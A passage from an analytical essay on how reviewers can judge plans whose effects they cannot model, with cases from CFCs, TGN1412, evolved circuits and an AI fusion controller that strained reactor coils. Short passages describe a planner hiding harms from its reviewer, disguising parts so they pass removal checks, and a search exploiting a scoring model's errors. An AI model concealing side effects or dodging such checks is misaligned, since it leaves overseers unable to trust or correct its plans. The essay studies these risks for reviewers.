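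Nobody could realistically have predicted the harm in 1930. Scientists had known about ozone since the nineteenth century, but the early measurements all came from the lowest part of the atmosphere (Rowland, 2006). Molina and Rowland relied on measurements of CFCs in the air, research into how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and laboratory rates for the chlorine reactions. Most of this work was only a few years old. Some scientists had seen the persistence of CFCs as useful, because an inert gas can reveal how air moves.

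However, Molina and Rowland started by asking what eventually removes these gases from the atmosphere, a question that requires no knowledge of ozone. A reviewer in 1930 could have asked the same thing, and would have learned that nobody knew. The question became more important as use grew. The 1930 tests were for refrigerators and air conditioning, but by 1972 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs, largely for aerosol cans.

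Calculations revealed the gap before anyone had measured the damage. In 1985 British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Rowland (1987), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, records that governments adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed in 1987 to control CFC emissions.

The 1974 calculation also had a gap, because it covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland warned that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere. Later research showed that reactions on polar cloud particles are a main reason the Antarctic losses are so severe. Molina and Rowland had not predicted those reactions, but they had correctly said where their model might be incomplete.

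### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It acted on T cells, a type of immune cell. As *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains, a T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through its receptor for foreign material and the other through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that the first signal was hardly necessary. Its developers expected this to multiply regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system, as it had in laboratory animals.

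The developers also tested the antibody in two species of macaque. According to *TGN1412*, they chose these monkeys because the outer part of CD28, where the antibody attaches, is identical in the monkeys and in humans, and the antibody binds to it about equally well in both. The developers measured how long the drug stayed in the blood and checked for harm from repeated doses. The monkeys had no obvious severe reaction.

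On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug. All six developed a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. All survived, some with permanent injuries. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* reports multiple organ dysfunction in "at least four" of the men, though other accounts often say that all six had organ failure.

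Investigators first suspected errors in things the reviewers had already considered. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts that the British medicines regulator ruled out contamination and found the drug was correctly made. Another theory was that the antibody binds less strongly in monkeys because their CD28 receptor differs from the human one by up to 4 per cent. Two years after the trial, *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* disproved this, reporting that the outer part of the receptor was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys sequenced. But when the researchers added TGN1412 to monkey T cells, the cells did not show the rise in calcium that marks activation.

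In 2010 researchers proposed an explanation involving effector memory cells, which are T cells that remain in the tissues after an infection and react quickly if it returns. In humans these cells carry CD28, and TGN1412 activated them. In the monkeys, the effector memory cells of the relevant type (CD4+) lack CD28, so the drug could not activate them. The reviewers had correctly compared the receptor's structure between species but had not compared which cells carry it.

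*Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says this difference between the species was unknown in 2006. But scientists could have found it, or at least a warning of it, with the methods of the time. The 2008 experiments used blood cells and standard techniques, and comparing human and monkey cells before the trial would have shown that they responded differently. *Living in LALA land?* notes that scientists already knew antibodies of this kind can trigger the release of inflammatory cytokines, which was a reason to make the comparison.

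The explanation from 2010 may also be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* argues that activation also depended on the other end of the antibody, the Fc region, which attaches to receptors on other cells, and that scientists seem to have underestimated this. The developers had considered those receptors too, and had taken the receptors' similarity across species as another reason to expect the monkeys to respond like humans.

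These two cases are famous because review failed. They show that a variable nobody knew about can cause serious harm, but not how often that happens, because nobody writes histories of the many products that had no such surprise.

### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time about as well as the ones they accepted. Later scientists thought of those theories and adopted them. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has conceived. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

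Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes the argument as a combination of two older ones: that the same evidence can support more than one theory, and that many past theories turned out to be false, so present ones may be too. A critical paper, *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025), describes it as an induction from every field and period of science to the present and future. That breadth is a weakness in review, because how often physicists overlooked rival theories of matter is weak evidence of how often toxicologists overlook an effect of a refrigerant.

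Philosophers who believe that science gets closer to the truth can reply that new theories usually keep the parts of old ones that made successful predictions. This is a reasonable defence of science, but it is less reassuring to a reviewer. The toxicity results for CFC-12 remained correct after the 1974 discovery, but CFC-12 still damaged the ozone layer. A reviewer whose beliefs are all true can still approve a disastrous plan if the harm depends on something those beliefs don't cover.

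A reviewer can conclude from Stanford's argument that any list of possible effects is probably incomplete, but not how likely the missing effects are to cause harm or which plans they affect. The argument applies equally to the alternatives, including doing nothing, so it can't by itself justify rejecting a plan.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Statisticians have tried to make room for the unconceived by adding one more hypothesis to the list, "something else". They call it the catch-all. Suppose a reviewer has hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$ and a catch-all $C$, and then receives evidence $E$. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of $H_1$ as

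$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)P(H_1)}{P(E \mid H_1)P(H_1) + \dots + P(E \mid H_n)P(H_n) + P(E \mid C)P(C)}.$$

The last term, $P(E \mid C)$, is hard to calculate because one has to know how likely the evidence would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of.

*G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces a debate about this between leading statisticians, published in 1962. Leonard Savage said that you can always complete a list of hypotheses with "something else", although the probability of any particular observation under it will be vague. George Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Dennis Lindley was content to give all unlisted hypotheses together a probability of ε, a letter mathematicians normally use for something tiny, and to treat every other result as conditional on their being false. Barnard replied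 that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

Suppose that before any animal tests, a reviewer thinks a drug has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, a 9 per cent chance of being harmful in a known way and a 1 per cent chance of being harmful in a way nobody has thought of. The animals then show no ill effects. A safe drug would always give this result, and a drug that is harmful in a known way would give it only one time in a hundred.

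| Hypothesis | Before the test | After, if the test always misses unconceived harm | After, if the test misses it one time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Harmful in a known way | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful in an unconceived way | 1% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The test deals well with the known dangers, whichever column is right. But the chance of harm that nobody had thought of still differs after the test by a factor of about a hundred between the last two columns, and the reviewer cannot tell which of them applies. The first of those two applied to TGN1412. The monkeys lacked the receptor on the cells that mattered, so their good health was no evidence against that danger.

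Savage thought the catch-all workable as long as one honestly believes that "something else" is improbable. Abner Shimony, a philosopher of science, recommended giving it a fairly high probability, because the right theory has often been one that nobody had proposed. Shimony's advice seems better for new kinds of plan, and Savage's for routine ones, such as another batch of a product with a long record under the same conditions. In either case the reviewer can say, "If my list is complete, the chance of harm is such and such." Barnard added that these conditional figures are not comparable if they depend on different lists. For example, two safety reports may both give a risk of one in a million even though one covers far more ways for the plan to go wrong.

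### The theory of growing awareness

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, learning rules possibilities out, so the set of possible states of the world shrinks. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), describes how the set can grow when someone discovers a new possibility, and what then happens to the old probabilities.

Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete statement of which outcome each available action would have. With two actions and two possible outcomes, there are $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to $3^2 = 9$, and discovering a third action raises it to $2^3 = 8$. A person may also discover that an action can lead to an outcome that seemed impossible for it. Their example comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Hospital staff stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without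 knowing that mosquitoes carry yellow fever and could breed in the bowls.

TGN1412 resembles the yellow fever case because doctors already knew about cytokine storms but didn't expect this drug to cause one. The people testing refrigerants in 1930 didn't know about ozone loss at all.

Karni and Vierø prove that, under certain assumptions about a person's preferences, a discovery leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If $\pi$ is the probability before the discovery and $\pi^*$ the probability after it, then for any two of the old states that had a positive probability,

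$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}.$$

For example, a reviewer might expect no reaction to a drug with probability 0.8 and a mild reaction with probability 0.2, then learn that a severe reaction is possible. If the reviewer gives the severe reaction a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The theory does not supply the 0.1. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and compare it to the way ordinary Bayesian theory leaves a person's starting probabilities open.

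The rule about ratios is also doubtful in some cases. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones. In the example above, the reviewer might learn about the severe reaction by discovering that the drug activates memory cells. That would make a mild reaction more likely relative to none, so the four-to-one ratio should fall. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends beliefs to the new set.

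The 2010 theory describes people who always believe their list is complete, so a reviewer can't use it to prepare for a surprise. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above". A person can give it a probability for each action and a value, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting. Their example is a choice between the familiar sea route from Spain to India around Africa and an untried one to the west. Only the western route has a real chance of leading to something nobody has imagined.

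This allows a reviewer to treat a novel plan as riskier than a familiar one without naming a danger, and it also shows what such a judgement implies. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and the worst known outcome 0. The familiar plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise leads to the worst known outcome. The new plan succeeds with probability 0.97, leads to the worst known outcome with probability 0.01 and ends in "none of the above" with probability 0.02. If $u$ is the value of "none of the above", the familiar plan is better only if

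$$0.95 > 0.97 + 0.02u, \quad \text{that is, if } u < -1.$$

A reviewer who rejects the new plan must therefore think that an unknown outcome would be, on average, much worse than the worst known one. This might be reasonable for a plan that could affect the whole atmosphere, but it probably isn't for a new flavour of caramel. The theory only makes the reviewer's beliefs and values consistent, so a reviewer who follows it can still be far too confident.

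### The chance that the safety argument is flawed

Another approach is to ask how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, for whatever reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a report can give only the probability of harm if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters to the reviewer is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

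In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reviewer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The result is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from one to about a thousand. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the courts, citing a physicist who spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ for a disaster at a particle collider.

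An argument is sound in this sense if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues illustrate a failure of theory with Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. A scientist who left it out today would be making a mistake in the model, because the theory is now available. Leaving out the chemistry of T2's solvent and the decomposition of sugar in Louisville were also mistakes in the model, while the ozone chemistry of CFCs was missing from the theory in 1930.

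The correction matters mainly when the stated risk is very low and the stakes are very high. If a report gives a 10 per cent chance of harm, allowing for flaws in its argument may raise the estimate to only 10.001 per cent. The correction raises the estimate only when the stated risk is low, and would lower it if the report gave harm as almost certain.

### Are the last two numbers only guesses?

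One objection is that nobody knows the chance of a flaw or the chance of harm if there is one, so the answer of one in a million is no better than the guesses behind it. The guesses do make a huge difference to the totals for a report that claims a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Harm if flawed: 1 in a million | Harm if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Harm if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
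| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

But a reviewer who accepts the report's figure is guessing too. One in a billion is roughly right only if the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of harm given a flaw, both unknown, is less than about one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the chance of harm given a flaw would have to be below one in a million. Anyone who claims this should have to argue for it. The formula is therefore more convincing as a reason to distrust very small figures than as a way to calculate the right one.

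*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, replies more generally that the probabilities used in decisions about risk come from expert judgement and are often imprecise and contested. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either. Since doing nothing is also a choice, the reviewer has to use the rough numbers available.

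There is some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers had been retracted, and which estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong. Allowing for greater care in risk assessment, Ord and colleagues consider one error per thousand simple calculations plausible. At that rate, an argument with ten such calculations has about a 1 per cent chance of containing an error.

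These figures are least helpful for flaws like the one in the safety case for CFC-12, which omitted ozone. Journals retract papers for faults that other scientists can see, and no scientist in 1930 could have seen this one. It went uncorrected for 44 years. A retraction rate is therefore only a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, and it may be far below the true rate in fields where the basic science is young.

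The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument mostly puts the reviewer back where they were before reading the argument, because it is not usually evidence of danger. A sensible estimate is then the rate at which plans of the same general kind cause such harm. That rate would be tiny for dropping a pencil, where, as Ord and colleagues point out, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe. It should be much higher for releasing hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year of a long-lasting gas. People can still disagree a lot about which comparison to use, and a planner who wants approval will prefer the mildest one.

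Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own method. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and reviewers should take reports at face value. The weighted average of the two answers is then $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

A second safety argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But two arguments that omit the same variable are not independent. The Bureau of Mines, the other laboratory that Frigidaire relied on, and Underwriters' Laboratories all tested whether CFC-12 was dangerous to people and animals nearby. Their agreement was good evidence that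 CFC-12 did not endanger those people and animals, but it provided no evidence about the effect on ozone.

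## Does a plan found by search rely more on effects the reviewer has not modelled?

The people who designed T2's process and those who chose CFC-12 could explain why they expected their plans to work. A search procedure can find a plan without such an explanation, because it generates many candidates, scores them and builds on the best. The winning plan may therefore work because of an effect that neither the planner nor the reviewer has modelled. Search favours unmodelled effects only if they raise the score or tend to accompany something that does. Whether this makes the plan more dangerous depends on how the harm relates to the score.

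### An evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an evolutionary search that configured a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This is a grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. Engineers normally treat each cell as a logic gate that is either on or off. That coarse model is adequate as long as they follow certain design rules, such as using a clock to give every gate time to settle. Thompson imposed no such rules on the search and provided no clock.

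The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times longer. Engineers would normally use a clock or external timing components to handle this difference in timescale, and many people thought the task was impossible without them.

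The search used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, which was configured by 1,800 bits. It began with 50 random strings of bits. The equipment loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from recombining and mutating earlier strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

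None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them gave a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

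Thompson then looked for the parts the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program picked cells at random, froze each one's output at a constant value, and left it frozen if performance did not suffer. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

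A reviewer with the digital model could have read all 1,800 bits and still had no reason to expect the circuit to work. They would also have judged the unconnected cells safe to delete. This is a small, harmless example of strong uncontainability, which a planner has if its strategies use causes the reviewer cannot model, so that even the exact plan would not look effective.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its location on the chip, though nobody had written either into the design. Tests in the original conditions could not have revealed this. During the search, the temperature of the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, and at each temperature the output was no longer steady for one of the two tones. When he loaded the final population into a different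 corner of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

### An accidental radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* describes a search for circuits of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that usually set the timing. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

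Other circuits also depended on their surroundings in the laboratory. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. A reviewer listing the relevant variables would be unlikely to have included the soldering iron.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation could not have invented the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance everything a circuit can respond to. This helps a reviewer, since a simulated search cannot reward an effect the simulator lacks. The plan it finds can still have such an effect when someone carries it out.

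### The fusion reactor controller

That happened with a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnets to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to run all 19 control coils of a reactor in Lausanne. They trained it in a simulator using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system receives a numerical reward for good results. They then ran the network on the reactor without further adjustment.

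The researchers left the reward loosely specified so that training could find its own methods. The controller learned to respect the limits they specified, such as the maximum current in a coil. It also combined two sets of coils that existing controllers typically keep separate. Freethink's *First AI controls plasma inside fusion reactor* quotes Federico Felici, one of the researchers, as saying that the controller made the expected plasma but used the magnets "in a completely different way".

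*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes an interview with Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project. He recalls that the controller stabilised the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. The reactor's physicists were surprised that this worked at all, and asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it successfully.

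Here the engineers knew the variable that the planner lacked. They could recognise the danger once they saw how the controller was using the coils. But the plan they had to judge was a network of 266,280 adjustable numbers, with no readable instruction to use those coils. A mechanical engineer might have caught the problem earlier by watching the coil currents in the simulator. Neither this case nor the evolved radio shows how common such problems are, because researchers mostly write up results that surprise them.

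Search in a simulator is also biased towards plans that the simulator overrates. Degrave and colleagues knew their simulator was inaccurate in certain conditions, so they penalised the controller for entering those conditions or ended the training run when it did. This works for errors the researchers already know about.

### How much search favours an effect

A simple calculation shows how strong the selection can be. Suppose an unmodelled effect $U$ varies among candidate plans with a standard normal distribution, so that its average is 0 and about two thirds of plans have a value between −1 and 1. Suppose also that performance depends on $U$ alone. Choosing the best of $n$ independent plans then means choosing the one with the largest $U$, whose expected value is

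$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$. For the best of 10 plans this is 1.54, and for the best of 1,000 it is 3.24.

Performance usually depends on other things besides $U$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $U$ and performance, and suppose the two are jointly normal. A plan whose performance is $p$ standard deviations above average then has an expected $U$ of $\rho p$, so the best of $n$ plans has an expected $U$ of $\rho\, m_n$. $U$ accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in performance.

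| Plans compared | $U$ accounts for all of the variation | Half | A tenth | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 | 0 |

These averages rise slowly, but the risk can rise much faster if harm begins at a threshold. Suppose a plan does harm when $U$ is above 3, which is the case for about one plan in 740. A reviewer who had seen a few hundred ordinary plans might well never have seen a harmful one. If performance depends on $U$ alone, the best of 10 plans has a 1.3 per cent chance of being harmful, and the best of 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. A safety record based on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence that a plan selected by a large search is safe.

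Most real searches build on partial successes instead of drawing independent plans, so they can go much further than the table suggests. Thompson's search made about 250,000 tests. Testing that many random strings would probably have found nothing nearly as good, since none of the first 50 showed any ability.

If the effect is unrelated to performance and to anything correlated with performance, $\rho$ is zero, and the best of a million plans is no more likely to have the effect than a plan picked at random. The correlation can also be negative. For example, a search for efficient engines will tend to reduce dangerous fuel leaks, even if nobody has thought of the danger, because leaked fuel is wasted.

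By definition, a side effect plays no part in how a plan reaches its goal, but it can still be correlated with the plan's success. For example, Frigidaire's safety requirements favoured the same chemical stability that let CFC-12 reach the stratosphere. A larger search using the same criteria might have found an even more stable gas without modelling ozone.

The calculation also applies to a planner who keeps revising a plan until the reviewer approves it. The score is then the reviewer's opinion, including the reviewer's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, in which a separate scoring model rated how unsafe each answer was. The search also found prompts that made the scoring model label safe answers as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the search's archive. The researchers had to replace the scores with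 a judge that compared answers. The search had rewarded the scoring model's errors as readily as real successes, even though nothing in the system was trying to deceive that model.

### What happens to things the goal leaves out

A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gives one reason why harm may be correlated with success. They consider a world with $L$ attributes that people value, such as health or clean air, and a machine whose objective mentions only some of them. The theorem makes several assumptions:

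- More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the machine's score.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state $s$ of the world is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it reaches the best feasible one.

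If the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve the score, so the state would not have been the best one.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. People value the sum $x + y$, but the machine maximises only $x$, so happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, so people are slightly better off despite losing all the beauty.

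The theorem therefore does not prove that an incomplete objective always does net harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of value, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level must be compact, which means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall forever within it. The loss then exceeds any given amount if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It holds even in the example where people end up better off, in which the lower bound of zero limits the damage. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though maximising the wrong thing can do harm there too.

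For a reviewer, the theorem's most important assumption is that the attributes compete for resources. The controller could use up the mechanical endurance of the reactor's coils without lowering its score. If an attribute uses none of the resources the planner needs, lowering it frees nothing, so the proof gives no reason to expect the planner to lower it. This agrees with the last column of the table. The theorem also concerns what the planner's objective leaves out, which may differ from what the reviewer's model leaves out. A reviewer whose model includes the variable missing from the objective can still reject the plan, as the physicists in Lausanne did.

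One remedy is to search less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on reducing the risks of a badly specified objective by limiting optimisation. In the selection calculation, comparing 10 plans instead of 1,000 roughly halves both the expected size of the unmodelled effect and the expected gain in performance. The lost performance would give a planner in a competitive business a strong reason not to search less.

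### Ignorance, indifference and intent

The right response to a dangerous plan depends partly on whether the planner does not know about the harm, does not care about it or intends it. The owners of T2 did not know about the second reaction and would presumably have changed their process if someone had told them, so information alone could have prevented the explosion.

An indifferent planner has a goal that gives the harm no weight, so telling it about the harm changes nothing. The fusion controller was both ignorant and indifferent. Even if the simulator had calculated the strain on the reactor perfectly, training would have produced the same behaviour unless the researchers had also added a penalty or a limit. Taking the coils away worked without either, but blocked only one way of straining the machine.

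A planner that is indifferent to harm may still have a reason to hide it. If the planner gains nothing from a rejected plan, it benefits from leaving the harm out of its description, because the reviewer is then more likely to approve the plan. A reviewer who asks such a planner about side effects cannot assume that the answer will be complete.

If the planner intends the harm, the search selects for it directly rather than producing it as a side effect, so it belongs in the table's first column of results. The search may also select for whatever the reviewer is likely to miss.

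A single plan may not be enough to tell these planners apart, since all of them could propose using the same coils. The reviewer can learn more from how the plan changes. A planner that drops the coils as soon as it learns about the strain was probably ignorant of it. One that drops them only after the reviewer adds a penalty was indifferent. If it then finds another way to cause the same damage, even though this sets back its stated goal, the reviewer has good reason to suspect intent.

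### What chaos puts out of reach

A planner cannot use every effect the reviewer has missed, because some are too unpredictable to plan around. AI Impacts compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers play chess better than people, but nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball, because the ball's motion is chaotic. A more intelligent player could only react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. For the same reason, AI Impacts dismisses stories in which an AI causes a catastrophe by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events.

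Chaos also limits what a search can find by accident. Thompson's equipment tested every circuit on ten bursts of sound, and a successful circuit had to perform well again in the next generation. An effect that varied from test to test would have added noise to the scores but given no lasting advantage. A search therefore mostly accumulates effects that repeat under the test conditions, which rules out a lot of exotic physics.

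This is a strong argument against plans that depend on predicting a long chain of delicate events, but a weaker one against plans that respond to events as they happen. Nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, but AI Impacts notes that people can partly control it by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. The fusion controller similarly held an unstable plasma in place by adjusting the coils 10,000 times a second. A planner can sometimes remove the chaos too, and has a reason to, since planning is easier in a more predictable world. Proving that a system with many variables is chaotic is also hard, so a reviewer can rarely be sure that a planner could not bring about a particular effect.

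Chaos does not prevent harm that can happen without hitting a particular target. Nobody could have predicted the path of a single CFC-12 molecule through the atmosphere, but the gas as a whole was bound to reach the stratosphere.

### Signs of an unmodelled effect

A plan that relies on an unmodelled effect may succeed where the coarse model predicts failure. Bird and Layzell report that their evolved oscillators did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. Swapping the transistors in a real circuit for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Together, these results showed that a variable was missing from the model, but not which one. A reviewer who doesn't know the science can still look for such discrepancies by writing down the model's prediction before a trial and treating an unexplained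 success as seriously as a failure.

The other sign is a part that seems to do nothing but cannot be removed without making the result worse, like the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit. If a step has no purpose in the reviewer's model, the reviewer can ask the planner to leave it out. If the plan then performs worse, that would show that the step does something the model doesn't represent.

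Removing apparently idle parts to see whether they matter requires a sensitive test. Freezing certain cells one at a time reduced performance too little for Thompson's program to detect, but freezing all of them together caused a noticeable loss. He had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch the occasional spike. A reviewer should therefore remove several idle parts together as well as one by one. A planner who expects this check could also give every part an ordinary purpose alongside its hidden one, so that no part looks idle.

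Both signs help a reviewer find unknown causes of a plan's success, but not unknown side effects. The controller's success surprised the physicists in Lausanne and drew attention to its use of the coils, but they recognised the strain only because they already knew about the mechanics. Refrigerators filled with CFC-12 cooled food for the reasons the engineers gave, and every part had a known purpose, so there was no surprise to investigate. An engineer could have removed the parts one by one and confirmed what each did without learning anything about CFC-12's effect on ozone.

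## Can experts, other AI systems or the planner supply the missing science?

A reviewer who lacks the relevant science may be able to get it from human experts, another AI system or the planner itself. Physicists have similarly worked out why designs found by automated search perform so well.

### Explaining a design after the fact

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time by comparing laser beams that travel along the four-kilometre arms of an L. After LIGO's first detection in 2015, the physicist Rana Adhikari and his team looked for ways to improve it using software that Mario Krenn had originally written for tabletop optics experiments. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how they gave the software a set of components and let it combine them freely. The first designs were too complicated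 for anyone to follow. Even after the team found a way to simplify them, they took months to understand what the software was doing.

The software had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, where light circulates. The ring probably uses ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known the trick. Although the theory existed, a physicist seeing the ring for the first time would not have known which old papers to look for.

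Explanation can also fall far behind discovery. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reports that about two years of work produced dozens of detector designs that seem better than human ones. Many of the tricks in them were still "completely alien" to the researchers, so they published 50 of the designs in a "Detector Zoo" for others to study.

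Krenn's group also searched for ways to entangle particles of light, that is, to put two of them into a single shared quantum state. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed a way to entangle particles that had never interacted. Krenn's software represented possible experiments as graphs and adjusted them until the predicted result matched the desired one. The experiment it found looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". It was a simpler design that borrowed from research on multiphoton interference, a different area. Krenn's group confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it would work, and in December 2024 a Chinese team led by Xiao-Song Ma built it successfully.

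Krenn's first reaction was a false alarm, in which a reviewer with a coarse model predicts failure for a plan that will succeed. Krenn could model the design's causes once his group had studied it, so it was not a case of strong uncontainability.

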